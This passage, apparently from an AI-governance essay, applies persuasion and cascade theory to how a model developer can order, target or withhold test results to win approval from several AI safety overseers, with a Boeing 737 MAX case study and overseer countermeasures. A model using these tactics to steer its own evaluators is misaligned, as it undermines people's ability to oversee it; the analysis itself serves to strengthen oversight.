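| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

In the top row, the overseers have the same threshold, so the developer can't exploit a difference between them. In the bottom row, the lenient overseer would approve a model without any evidence, so the developer asks for its verdict before testing starts. If overseers agreed on a common threshold, they would remove this kind of gain without any rule about timing, although governments with different attitudes to risk may find a threshold harder to agree on than a timetable.

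### The best order

When overseers only approve or refuse, and good news for one is never bad news for another, the developer should start with the overseer closest to approving, then go to the next closest, and so on. The developer gains as much from this order as it would from private messages. With three overseers that ask the same question and have thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it gets 2.17 approvals per model, compared with 1.88 if they judge together.

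The nearest overseer is the one with the smallest gap between its prior and its threshold, which isn't always the one with the lowest threshold. Suppose a cybersecurity agency has a threshold of 0.9 and a prior of 0.85 that the model is safe in its field, while a biosecurity agency has a threshold of 0.7 and a prior of 0.5. The developer should go to the cybersecurity agency first, even though its threshold is higher.

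The rule fails when the same result makes one overseer more likely to clear a product and another less likely. Suppose a developer sells an AI model and an app that runs on it. After an accident, everyone knows that exactly one of the two is defective, each with probability 0.5. One overseer clears the model if it is at least 80% sure that the app is defective. Another clears the app if it is at least 80% sure that the model is defective. If they judge together, no result can satisfy both, so the developer gets at most one clearance per accident.

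The developer gains more by sequencing the verdicts. Out of 1,000 such accidents, it can design a first investigation that leads the first overseer to clear the model in 625. In the other 375, the investigation proves that the model was defective, so the second overseer clears the app. The developer then investigates the 625 cases further. The second overseer starts these with a 0.2 probability that the model was defective. In a quarter of them, about 156, the developer can raise this to 0.8, and the second overseer clears the app too. Both products are then back on the market even though everyone knows that one of them is defective. In total, the developer gets an average of 1.156 clearances per accident.

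Khantadze and colleagues give the example of two American murder trials with the same prosecutor and judge. The prosecutor first presented one man as the main culprit, then several months later argued that another man had fired the shots.

### An order that responds to the results

So far, the developer has fixed the order in advance. Khantadze and colleagues also consider a *flexible* order, in which the developer can look at each result before deciding whom to ask next, or whether to wait.

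In the accident example, the developer starts with an investigation that is equally likely to point to the app or the model and leaves everyone 80% sure. It then asks for a verdict from whichever overseer is now ready to clear the product they oversee. Next, it investigates further and persuades the other overseer a quarter of the time. This gives 1.25 clearances per accident, and both products go back on the market in 250 cases out of 1,000. The fixed order did worse because, whenever the first investigation pointed to the model, it left the second overseer certain when 80% would have been enough.

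Khantadze and colleagues prove that a flexible order does as well as private messages if each overseer's question has two possible answers. In their method, which they call the Pacman procedure, the developer releases evidence in steps small enough that no overseer's belief jumps past the point where the developer wants to stop. As soon as one overseer's belief reaches its threshold, or falls too low for any hope of approval, the developer asks for that overseer's verdict and continues with the others.

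| Two overseers | Together | Fixed order | Flexible order | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, thresholds 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.458 | 1.458 | 1.458 |
| Opposed questions, both thresholds 0.8 | 1 | 1.156 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Unrelated questions, thresholds 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.458 | 1.458 | 1.458 | 1.458 |

A developer with a flexible order doesn't need to design tests. Results might come from users, outside researchers and other companies, and the developer would only have to choose when to ask each overseer. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2025) finds something similar for a single decision-maker. In its model, evidence arrives over time, and the sender can blur it or delay the decision, with a growing penalty for delay. The sender's best plan is to leave the evidence fully informative and persuade only by choosing when the decision happens. An overseer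 could therefore check all the test reports, find them honest and complete, and still have given its verdict at the moment that suited the developer.

Khantadze and colleagues point out that a company can't always keep the order flexible, since it may have to choose the order of its applications before it starts to collect evidence. This restriction is weak for AI developers, because hardly anything commits them to an order.

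The results weaken somewhat if overseers care about more than a yes-or-no fact. One might worry mostly about weapons and another about hacking, and each might tolerate some of the other danger. If the overseers can be ranked so that each approves in every case where a stricter one would, the developer still does better with verdicts given in order than with joint verdicts, and the most lenient overseer should still go first. But in general, neither a fixed nor a flexible order serves the developer as well as private messages.

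### When ordering gains nothing

If overseers ask unrelated questions, the developer gains nothing by choosing the order of their verdicts (third row of the table above). The biosecurity agency then learns nothing from a result about hacking, so the developer can publish the ideal evidence for each agency at the same time. Real questions about AI models are rarely completely unrelated, because a generally more capable model tends to be better at both hacking and biology, and the safeguards for one often resemble those for the other.

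A developer also gains nothing from sequencing results for a single overseer with a single decision, as long as the overseer updates its beliefs correctly. Such an overseer reaches the same belief whether ten results arrive together or one at a time. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who updates too cautiously, moving only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior, and find that releasing evidence in steps often helps the sender. Suppose that an overseer always moves half of the way, and approves a model once it is at least 80% confident that the model is safe. A conclusive demonstration of safety raises its confidence from 50% to 75%, which is not enough. A second demonstration of the same thing raises it to 87.5%, and the overseer approves, although a correct reasoner would have learned nothing from the repeat. An overseer that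 habitually discounts a developer's reports should therefore watch for repeated reports of the same good news.

Sequencing also doesn't help the developer when it needs every overseer to approve and the overseers look ahead. Suppose that releasing any of the 1,200 models in the earlier example requires both approvals. The lenient overseer can reason that its own approval will matter only if the strict one later approves as well. It can safely approve the 1,000 models, because the strict overseer will stop 250 of them. The developer releases 750 models, as it would if the two had judged together.

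Looking ahead matters more when questions are opposed. If both products in the accident example can return to the market only when both overseers agree, the first overseer should refuse even when it is 80% sure that the app is to blame. Its approval would matter only if the second overseer later approved too, which would happen only if further evidence pointed to the model. Khantadze and colleagues prove in general that when a developer needs unanimous approval from overseers who reason this way, the best sequence gains it no more than joint verdicts would.

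A majority vote doesn't give the same protection. Khantadze and colleagues have an example with three voters, two of whom must approve. The first two ask the same question, with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8. The third asks the opposite question, with a threshold of 0.8, and all the priors are 0.5. If they vote together, the developer can win only by convincing the first two, which it does with probability 5/8 (63%). If they vote in turn, it first tries to raise the first voter's belief to 0.7, and it succeeds and gets one approval with probability 5/7 (71%). It then releases a result that moves the belief on the first question to either 0.8 or 0.2. The second voter approves at 0.8 and the third approves at 0.2, so the developer gets its majority either way, and its overall chance of success is 5/7. The first voter looks ahead and still approves, since its vote leads to approval whichever way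 the second result goes.

### What unanimity does to persuasion

*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) studies groups whose members must all agree. One of its motivating cases is an industry body that needs several regulators to approve a project. As in Khantadze and colleagues' model, the sender designs the evidence in advance and each regulator cares about its own aspect of the project. But here the regulators decide jointly, so each must consider what the others' approvals imply.

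If all the regulators are in effect asking the same question, the sender does exactly as well as if it faced only the strictest one. Bardhi and Guo's formula for the probability that a bad project gets through is *p*/(1 − *p*) divided by *l*, where *p* is the prior probability that a project is good and *l* is the strictest regulator's loss from a wrong approval divided by its gain from a right one. With *p* equal to 0.5 and *l* equal to 4, a quarter of bad projects get through, which matches the 150 out of 600 unsafe models in the two-overseer example. The more lenient regulators benefit, because the evidence has to be better than they would have required.

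Bardhi and Guo also prove that under unanimity it makes no difference whether the regulators vote together or in turn, in what order they vote, or whether they see each other's evidence. A unanimity rule would therefore remove the gain from sequencing without anyone having to monitor the timing. Adding a regulator also never helps the sender.

What the evidence covers matters more. Bardhi and Guo compare comprehensive evidence, where each regulator's results can depend on every aspect of the project, with targeted evidence, where each regulator gets results only about its own aspect. The sender always does at least as well with comprehensive evidence. With targeted evidence, the sender sometimes tells the strictest regulator the full truth about its aspect, even though less would persuade it, because that regulator's approval then reassures the others. In one of their examples, three regulators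 consider a wrong approval 41, 40 and 39 times as bad as a right one is good. The first learns exactly whether its aspect is sound, while the second and third receive recommendations to approve about 61% and 64% of the time when their aspects are bad. The strictest regulator never prefers comprehensive evidence, but the more lenient ones may prefer either kind.

If a project can be approved without every regulator's agreement, and the sender can give each regulator a private recommendation based on comprehensive evidence, the sender can get its project approved almost every time, however bad it is. Suppose there are two regulators and either can approve the project alone. The sender nearly always recommends approval to both. Each regulator knows that its own verdict matters only in the rare case where the other has received a recommendation to refuse, and the sender arranges for that case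 to arise mostly when the project is good. So each regulator follows its recommendation, and bad projects are approved along with good ones.

I don't expect real overseers to behave quite like this, because the result depends on each of them considering only the case in which its verdict is decisive and never discussing the evidence with the others. Bardhi and Guo note that if the regulators agree on what evidence would justify approval and can talk before they vote, they may pool what they know and vote on all of it, which could leave the sender worse off. Still, the result is a good reason to be wary of a rule such as "any two of three institutes must approve" when the developer briefs each institute separately.

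No current rule makes a frontier model's worldwide release depend on every overseer's approval, and governments would be reluctant to give each other a veto. A smaller group, such as two institutes that already test together, could agree to publish a favourable verdict only if every member reaches one.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

The developer in the two-overseer example knows both thresholds exactly. If it doesn't, it has to leave a margin. Suppose it considers 0.6 and 0.7 equally likely for the lenient overseer's threshold. Aiming for 0.6 would win approval with probability 5/12, because the overseer would refuse if its threshold were 0.7. Aiming for 0.7 wins approval with probability 5/7, whichever threshold is correct. The developer therefore supplies the stronger evidence, and the overseer's approvals of unsafe models fall from 33% to 21% of all cases.

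Part of this protection disappears if the developer can apply twice, because it can start with evidence that reaches 0.6 and add more only if the overseer refuses. This raises its average chance of approval to 77%. An overseer that keeps its threshold secret should therefore limit repeat applications, or at least be careful about telling the developer how close it came. But an overseer can't use a higher threshold to get better evidence unless it announces that threshold.

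The developer's gain depends mostly on the assumption that verdicts are final. If the lenient overseer could freely withdraw approvals, it would withdraw 250 of them after the last five tests, and the developer would be back at 1.25. A *reopening duty* is meant to make verdicts less final by requiring an overseer to reconsider its verdict when new results arrive. Overseers can easily revise many verdicts on AI models on paper, as METR did when it reviewed two versions of the same Anthropic report, but the consequences can be harder to undo. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, no overseer can recall the copies.

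The lenient overseer in the model also can't wait for the five remaining tests, even though it may know they are coming and would rather see them first. Whether a real overseer can wait depends largely on what happens if it gives no verdict. A regulator whose approval the law requires can say "not yet". A voluntary tester is in a weaker position because the developer can release without it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The tester may then prefer giving an early verdict on thin evidence to having no influence.

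In the model, the developer's payoff is the total value of the approvals it gets. This seems reasonable when approvals open separate markets, so that a British approval is worth something whether or not the Europeans agree. The approvals needn't be equally valuable. In the two-overseer example, the developer gains 5/24 of the lenient approval's value by choosing the order, as long as the strict approval is worth at least a third as much as the lenient one. But a developer that needs only one approval gains nothing by choosing the order. It goes to the lenient overseer, gets approval with probability 5/6 and stops. This is forum shopping, which calls for a different remedy.

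Approvals might also be worth more together than apart, for instance if a second one reassures large customers. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) covers such payoffs and proves that the advantage of private messages over public ones grows at most in proportion to the number of receivers. Choosing the order of verdicts can't beat private messages in this setting, so the same limit applies. If a developer simply adds up its approvals from two overseers, ordering can at most double the total, because the developer could always have aimed one public set of results at the more promising overseer and ignored the other.

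These figures also assume that the overseers know which tests the developer ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) relaxes this assumption for a single receiver. The sender publicly commits to one test, but can then run more in private and show only the results it likes. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender would benefit from running more after its ideal test, the sender can't get the full benefit of persuasion in any equilibrium. An overseer who suspects hidden tests is therefore harder to sway than the one in the example, but 1.458 is no longer an upper limit if the overseer doesn't suspect them.

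Finally, the overseers in the model see only what the developer shows them. A lenient overseer that tested for the remaining five faults itself before giving its verdict would escape the trap. But testing is expensive, and an overseer may skip it if the developer's evidence already looks good enough. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) studies a lobbyist and a committee whose members can pay to investigate for themselves, but leaves sequential voting in this setting to future research. So we don't yet know from theory how much an overseer's ability to run its own tests reduces the gain from going to the lenient overseer first.

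## Judge whether one overseer's approval will carry the others

In Khantadze and colleagues' model, every overseer sees every result, so a later overseer learns nothing new from an earlier verdict. Real overseers often see a verdict without the results behind it. They have to guess what the earlier overseer found, and a developer may be able to use one approval to get the next.

### When two approvals outweigh a failed test

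*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has some private information and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why. One example is a journal referee who hears that two other journals have rejected a paper.

Suppose half of all AI models are safe, and an overseer approves any model that is more likely to be safe than not. Each overseer runs its own test, which gives the right answer two times in three. If an overseer's evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

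Suppose there are 54 models, of which 27 are safe. The first overseer sees only its own test, so it approves 18 safe models and 9 unsafe ones. The second overseer approves all the models from this group that also pass its own test, which are 12 of the 18 safe ones and 3 of the 9 unsafe ones. For the remaining 12 models, the failed test and the first overseer's approval cancel out, so the second overseer approves half of them, 3 safe and 3 unsafe. Both overseers have then approved 15 safe models and 6 unsafe ones.

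The third overseer tests these 21 models, and 5 of the safe ones and 4 of the unsafe ones fail. A model with two approvals that fails the third test has a 5/9 (56%) chance of being safe, and the third overseer approves it despite the failure. It would also have approved a model that passed, so its verdict no longer depends on its test. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an *informational cascade*. The fourth overseer knows that the third approval adds no information, so it is in the same position as the third, as is every overseer after it.

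With these numbers, 2/7 of unsafe models (29%) end up approved by every later overseer. A single overseer using only its own test would have approved 33%, so a long line of overseers adds little protection. If nine overseers published their test results and went with the majority, they would approve only 14% of unsafe models. Bikhchandani and colleagues write more generally that a long enough run of contrary results changes people's behaviour when they can see each other's evidence, but never does when they can see only each other's choices. Overseers who want to learn from each other should therefore exchange results as well as verdicts.

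Cascades are also fragile. Twenty approvals provide no more evidence of safety than two, because the last eighteen overseers ignored their own tests. If someone publishes one new failed test of the same quality, the odds that the model is safe fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next overseer whose own test fails will refuse to approve it.

Cautious overseers are more likely to spread refusals than approvals. With an approval threshold of 0.8, every overseer refuses if the tests are right only two times in three. If the tests are right nine times in ten, it still takes two approvals to start a cascade of approvals, but a refusal by the first overseer makes all the others refuse. Only about 1% of unsafe models then end up approved by everyone, while about 11% of safe ones end up refused by everyone. A developer facing strict overseers therefore has good reason to care who judges first.

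Bikhchandani and colleagues' model fixes the order in advance and gives everyone a free test. Real testing is expensive, and an overseer that would approve regardless of the result has no reason to pay for a test.

### What changes when investigation is costly

*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies a sponsor who wants a group to approve a project. The sponsor can give information to some members and not others, and use one member's support to win over the rest. In a *persuasion cascade*, one overseer investigates and approves, and others approve because the first one did, without investigating themselves.

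Each member gains *G* if an approved project suits it and loses *L* if it doesn't. At first, a member knows only the probability that the project will suit it. It can find out for certain by studying a detailed report, but only if the sponsor provides one. Studying the report reduces the member's payoff by *c*, and nobody else can verify whether the member studied it.

A member deciding alone falls into one of four groups. The second column below assumes that the gain and the loss are both 1 and that investigating costs 0.1.

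| Prior chance of benefit | In the example | Caillaud and Tirole's name | With the report | Without the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below *c*/*G* | Below 0.1 | Hard-core opponent | Refuses | Refuses |
| From there to *L*/(*G* + *L*) | 0.1 to 0.5 | Mellow opponent | Investigates | Refuses |
| From there to 1 − *c*/*L* | 0.5 to 0.9 | Moderate ally | Investigates | Approves |
| Above that | 0.9 or more | Champion | Approves without investigating | Approves |

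The thresholds come from comparing three payoffs. With a prior of *p*, refusing is worth 0. Approving without investigating is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.5. Investigating and then approving only suitable projects is worth *p* − 0.1, which beats refusing when *p* is above 0.1 and beats approving without investigating when *p* is below 0.9. The middle threshold, 0.5, is the approval threshold from the earlier sections.

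A moderate ally would like to see the report but will approve without it, so the sponsor withholds it. An overseer known to lean towards approval may therefore get less evidence than a sceptical one. If investigating costs 0.3 instead of 0.1, members become champions at 0.7, so an understaffed overseer may approve models that a better-funded one would have checked.

### Why the developer approaches the friendliest credible overseer

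Suppose a developer needs approval from two overseers, a cyber agency that cares only about hacking and a safety institute that cares about hacking and biological weapons. Any model that satisfies the institute will also satisfy the agency. Gains and losses are still 1, and investigating costs 0.1. The agency has a prior of 0.7 that a model will suit it, and the institute has a prior of 0.4.

The institute won't approve a model without evidence that raises its belief that the model suits it. The developer gives its report to the agency, which investigates and approves 700 of 1,000 models. Of these, 400 also suit the institute, so the agency's approval raises the institute's belief from 0.4 to 400/700, or 0.57. Because this is above 0.5, the institute approves all 700 without investigating. The probability that both approve is 0.7, although 300 of the approved models are bad by the institute's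 standard.

If the developer had given the report to the institute instead, the institute would have approved only the 400 models that suit it. The agency would then have approved the same models, since it knows that any model that suits the institute also suits the agency. The developer therefore prefers to persuade the friendlier overseer, as long as that overseer's approval will convince the other. In the next table, the institute's prior stays at 0.4 and the agency's varies.

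| Agency's prior | Institute's belief if the agency investigates and approves | Who investigates | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | Agency | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | Agency | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | Agency | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.47 | Institute | 0.40 |

A friendlier agency helps the developer until the agency's prior reaches 0.8. At 0.85, the agency would approve so many models that its approval would raise the institute's belief only to 0.47, which isn't enough. The developer then has to let the institute investigate, and the chance of approval falls to 0.4.

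Champions are no use for starting a cascade, because they don't investigate. Suppose the institute's prior is 0.48. If the agency's prior is 0.88, the developer gets approval 88% of the time. If the agency's prior rises to 0.92, the agency stops investigating, and the institute learns nothing from its approval. The chance of approval drops to 48%, even though the institute would have trusted an approval based on a real investigation.

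An overseer can also become a champion because it has little to lose. In the original example, suppose the agency loses only 0.3 from a wrong approval. It would then stop investigating once its prior reached 0.67. Since its prior is 0.7, it would approve everything, and the institute would have to investigate instead. Caillaud and Tirole prove that reducing the friendlier member's potential loss can reduce the sponsor's chance of approval in this way.

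In larger groups, the developer's best target is often someone other than the friendliest overseer or the one with the deciding vote. Suppose five overseers have priors of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with interests nested in the same way, and the developer needs four approvals. It should give the report to the overseer at 0.8, whose approval is just enough to persuade the one at 0.4. If it needs all five approvals, it must also persuade the overseer at 0.2, and only an investigation by that overseer or the one at 0.4 would be enough. It chooses the one at 0.4, and its chance of approval falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

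### How overseers can avoid following too easily

In the first agency and institute example, the cascade works only because the institute doesn't have the report. After the agency's approval, the institute is only 57% sure that a model will suit it, and it would want to investigate unless it were at least 90% sure. Content parity would therefore break this cascade. With the report, the institute would investigate the 700 models that the agency approves out of every 1,000, and would approve 400 of them instead of all 700. Its total payoff would rise from 100 to 330, after paying for the investigations.

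The institute can't count on the agency to pass the report on. Once the agency knows that a model suits it, it wants the model approved as much as the developer does, and a second investigation could only put that approval at risk. Caillaud and Tirole admit that this result is fragile, because if an investigation might give the wrong answer, the first investigator may want someone to check its work. AI tests are far from perfect, so testing institutes have a better reason to share files than the members of Caillaud and Tirole's committee do.

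For the institute to follow the agency, the two must also share some interests. If what suits the agency is unrelated to what suits the institute, the institute learns nothing from the agency's approval, and no cascade can start. Caillaud and Tirole model the overlap by assuming that two members' interests are nested with some probability and independent otherwise. With priors of 0.7 for the agency and 0.4 for the institute, the institute follows only if the probability that their interests are nested is at least 58%.

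Adding an overseer with a veto can make approval more likely. Suppose an overseer puts the prior probability that a model will suit it at 0.09, too low to justify an investigation that lowers its payoff by 0.1. On its own, it refuses every model. A second overseer with a veto then joins, with a prior of 0.15, and every model that suits the first also suits the second. The second overseer investigates and approves 15% of models. The first now believes that an approved model will suit it with probability 0.09/0.15, or 0.6, so it approves too. The chance of approval rises from zero to 15%, and the first overseer is better off because it approves more models that suit it than models that don't.

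Bardhi and Guo found that an extra veto never helps the sender, but the regulators in their model can study the evidence without spending money or effort. When investigating takes money or effort, an extra overseer may be the only one willing to do it.

Refusing to let the developer brief one overseer may not protect the group. Caillaud and Tirole prove that committee members as a group never gain from such a refusal if either their priors and interests are symmetric or the gain from a right approval is larger than the loss from a wrong one. Members generally want more communication, and blocking it can prevent good projects from going ahead.

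For AI safety, however, the loss from a wrong approval is probably larger than the gain from a right one, and then blocking can help. Suppose the loss is four times the gain, and the agency and the institute have priors of 0.85 and 0.7. If the developer briefs the agency, the institute follows, and their combined payoff per 1,000 models is 850. If the agency turns down the briefing, the developer has to persuade the institute, and the combined payoff is 1,300. The agency's own payoff falls by 50, so it might need to be persuaded to turn down the briefing.

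Overseers should also find out whether anyone has checked the model. Suppose that two overseers have identical interests and both put the prior probability that a model is good at 0.4. Out of 1,000 models, the developer secretly gives the report to one overseer for 250, to the other for another 250, and to neither for the remaining 500. An overseer without the report doesn't know whether the other has it. If it approves whenever it has no report, 300 of the resulting approvals will be good and 300 bad, which is just acceptable. The developer therefore gets 700 approvals, 500 of them for models that nobody checked, compared with only 400 if it always gave one overseer the report.

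Caillaud and Tirole call this "constructive ambiguity". It fails as soon as the two overseers tell each other whether they have the report, which they could do in a short phone call.

The sponsor in these examples knows no more than the members about whether the project will suit them. If it does know more, its best outcome is still the one in which it behaves as if it didn't. But members may become suspicious when the sponsor won't let them investigate, and it may then have to allow more investigations. An overseer can encourage the sponsor to allow more by treating a refusal of access as a bad sign.

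### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines tended to push its nose up in certain turns. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS had activated on both flights.

Before American airlines could fly the MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the aircraft was airworthy and how much training its pilots needed. Separate groups with different staff and reporting lines made the two decisions. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing describes what each group knew, in a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true.

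| Date | Airworthiness staff | Training group |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Not stated | Boeing says that MCAS works only in sharp, high-speed turns |
| Later | Boeing discloses that MCAS now works at nearly all speeds | Boeing does not disclose the change |
| August 2016 | Not stated | Provisionally requires no more than computer-based training |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Not stated | Boeing twice asks it to delete MCAS from its report |
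| July 2017 | Not stated | Publishes its report without mentioning MCAS |
| After the October 2018 crash | Not stated | Learns of the change |

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the training requirement low. Pilots could complete computer-based training on a tablet in hours, while simulator training would have taken longer and cost airlines more. In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX discovered the change to MCAS in a simulator and wrote to a fellow Boeing pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two pilots then hid the change from the training group, which agreed to remove MCAS from its report. Training materials and manuals for American airlines also omitted MCAS.

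This was selective disclosure but not a persuasion cascade. The training group relied on Boeing's description of MCAS, and nothing in the statement of facts suggests that it relied on the airworthiness staff's approval. The group made its provisional decision about seven months before the FAA certified the aircraft. The Department of Justice found that the misconduct was not pervasive at Boeing and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Two employees were able to keep information from the training group because the two FAA groups didn't compare what they knew.

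The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international team's review of the FAA's work, found that even the airworthiness side had a poor picture of MCAS. Boeing had spread the information over many documents, delivered it to "disconnected groups", and not updated some of the certification documents to describe the expanded system. This is compatible with the Department of Justice's account, since some staff can know about a change that the formal documents don't explain. The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

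The training group couldn't easily have asked for what was missing because, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded, it would not have known that its information was insufficient. The review team recommended telling the training group about every difference between the old and new aircraft, whether or not engineers considered it important for safety. This would come close to content parity within a single agency.

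Foreign regulators had less opportunity to check for themselves, and the evidence that they followed the FAA is stronger, though incomplete. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 MAX for Return to Service* (2021), Patrick Ky, head of the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), told members of the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA approved. Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021) describes a decade in which regulators increasingly relied on each other's safety judgments, partly under pressure to be more efficient.

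But the Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that EASA and its Canadian counterpart each did their own reviews of how Boeing developed the MAX's systems, so they did not simply copy the FAA's verdict. Ky was also speaking after two crashes, when a European regulator had good reason to emphasise the FAA's role. European reliance on the FAA therefore seems to have been substantial but partial. It is hard to say how much EASA would have found with a fuller review.

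The FAA's approval also involved less independent checking than a foreign regulator might have assumed. The FAA let Boeing staff approve much of the certification work on its behalf, including safety documents about MCAS. About 1,500 people worked in the part of Boeing that did this, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Most aviation regulators delegate some work this way, so foreign authorities presumably knew about the practice, but they may not have known how little the FAA understood about MCAS.

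After the crashes, EASA stopped relying on the FAA for this aircraft. Claims Journal reports that EASA insisted on reviewing all the critical systems itself, which irritated Boeing and some American officials. It also ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions before clearing the MAX in January 2021. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* says that the FAA's processes inform other authorities, but that each took its own action to return the aircraft to service. Bikhchandani and colleagues' theory predicts that new public evidence can break a habit of following, but in this case the evidence was two fatal crashes.

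### Would one AI overseer follow another?

An overseer can calculate whether another's approval should persuade it. Suppose it thinks a model has a 0.6 probability of being safe and requires 0.8 to approve it. If the other overseer approves 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, its approval raises the probability to 0.83, so the first overseer can reasonably approve too. If the other overseer instead approves 40% of unsafe models, the probability rises only to 0.78, which is too low. Few AI overseers have a long enough record to estimate these rates well, but rough answers to the following questions would help.

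1. What did the overseer believe before it heard the other verdict? It should write down a probability and its reasons first. Otherwise, it will be hard to tell later how much the verdict influenced it.
2. Did the other overseer run its own tests, or did it review the developer's? It may also have relied on a third overseer, in which case two approvals rest on one investigation.
3. Has it ever refused a model or published an unfavourable finding? If it would have approved anyway, its approval contains no news.
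4. What would a wrong approval cost it? A private evaluator might lose its reputation, while a body whose verdict nobody remembers loses very little.
5. Did it test the same model version, with the same safeguards, for the same dangers? A verdict on hacking says little about biological weapons.
6. Could the second overseer get the results or the model and check for itself? If it has access but lacks staff, it needs more money or a joint test. If the developer has refused access, it should be suspicious.
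7. Would it still approve if its own test failed? An overseer that answers yes is already in a cascade, and others shouldn't count its approval as further evidence.

The first and last questions are the most revealing, but only if the overseer answers them honestly. An outsider can instead look for indirect signs, such as an overseer doing much less testing whenever another has already approved the model, or repeating another's mistake. Agreement alone is weak evidence of this influence, because two competent institutes that test the same model should usually agree.

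The verdicts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models described earlier don't show that any overseer followed another's approval. AISI tested the models itself, and METR based its agreement with Anthropic in May partly on its own evaluations. When AISI and its American counterpart test together, they share evidence before either reaches a verdict, which is different from one trusting the other's approval.

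These bodies are the least likely to follow, though, because they have the staff and access to investigate. A cascade is more likely among agencies that lack staff or access, such as the European cybersecurity agencies that had no access to Mythos Preview. If they had needed a view on the model, AISI's published evaluation would have been an obvious place to look. An agency that relies on someone else's verdict may never publish its own, so it is unclear whether any AI overseer has already followed another. The best evidence would be internal advice from such an agency showing what it planned to test before another overseer approved the model and what it tested afterwards.

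## Detect results shown to one overseer and withheld from another

An overseer that follows another's approval knows the approval exists, but when a developer shows a bad result to only one overseer, the others may not know there is anything to ask for. Overseers can treat a developer's silence as bad news, as Kamenica and Gentzkow noted, but only if they know a test took place.

### Why silence should give a developer away

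*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, because buyers can count the apples later, but can stay silent. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven the seller would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

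The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model has a safety score between 0 and 100. A developer with a score of 100 will publish it. The best score a silent developer could have is then 99, so a developer with 99 publishes too, and so on down to zero. Economists call this *unravelling*.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion and suggested a regulated firm and its regulator as one application. The result depends on the regulator being able to detect that the firm is withholding something. In effect, the regulator must be able to check the firm's claim that it has reported everything it knows.

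Milgrom also considered a decision-maker who has time for only some of the evidence. If a developer has twenty reports and the overseer can read five, the developer shows its five best. The overseer assumes the other fifteen are no better than the worst of the five. It learns less than it would from all twenty, but it isn't misled, because it knows how many reports there are.

### When a developer can safely stay silent

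Company managers often keep quiet about forecasts that would change their share price, even when publishing them wouldn't harm the business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why. In the relevant one, investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager who withholds bad news looks the same as one who has no news.

In the earlier example, half of all models are safe, and 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass the test. Suppose the developer publishes a pass and withholds a failure, and the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. Out of 1,000 models, 500 are untested, and 200 of the 500 tested ones fail. The overseer hears nothing about these 700 models, of which 275 are safe, so when it hears nothing about a model, it puts the chance that the model is safe at 39%.

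| Overseer's estimate of the chance that the developer ran the test | Chance that the model is safe if the developer says nothing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 20% | 47% |

A developer with a failed test does much better when overseers are unsure whether it ran one. A developer that didn't run the test does worse, because the overseer's belief falls from 50% to 39%, so it has good reason to prove that it isn't withholding a result.

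A second overseer that has seen the failed test can undo the developer's advantage just by telling the first overseer that the test took place, without passing on the result. The first overseer's belief then falls from 39% to 13%, as if it had seen the failure itself. Overseers that can't share confidential results can therefore still protect each other by sharing lists of tests.

### What a reported pass is worth when there were hidden runs

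A developer can also publish one result and hide others from the same test. With the pass rates above, a single pass suggests a 75% chance that the model is safe. But suppose the developer ran the test three times and reported only the best result. Out of 1,000 safe models, 999 would pass at least once. Out of 1,000 unsafe models, 657 would also pass at least once, because an unsafe model fails all three runs only 34.3% of the time. The true chance that a model with a reported pass is safe is therefore 999/1,656, or about 60%.

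| Runs, with only the best reported | Safe models with a pass to report | Unsafe models with a pass to report | Chance that a model with a reported pass is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |

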